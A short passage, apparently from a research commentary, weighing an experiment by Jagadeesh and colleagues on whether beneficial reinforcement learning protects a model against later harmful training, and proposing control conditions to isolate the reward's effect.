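However, the beneficial model differed from the other one in both the special conversations and all of its ordinary reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning might entrench some behaviors whatever the reward, and they warn that training could entrench unwanted traits in the same way. Putting the model with only ordinary reinforcement-learning data through the same harmful training would show how much the beneficial reward contributed. Testing a model fine-tuned on fixed beneficial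 responses would show whether the model needed to learn from its own actions.
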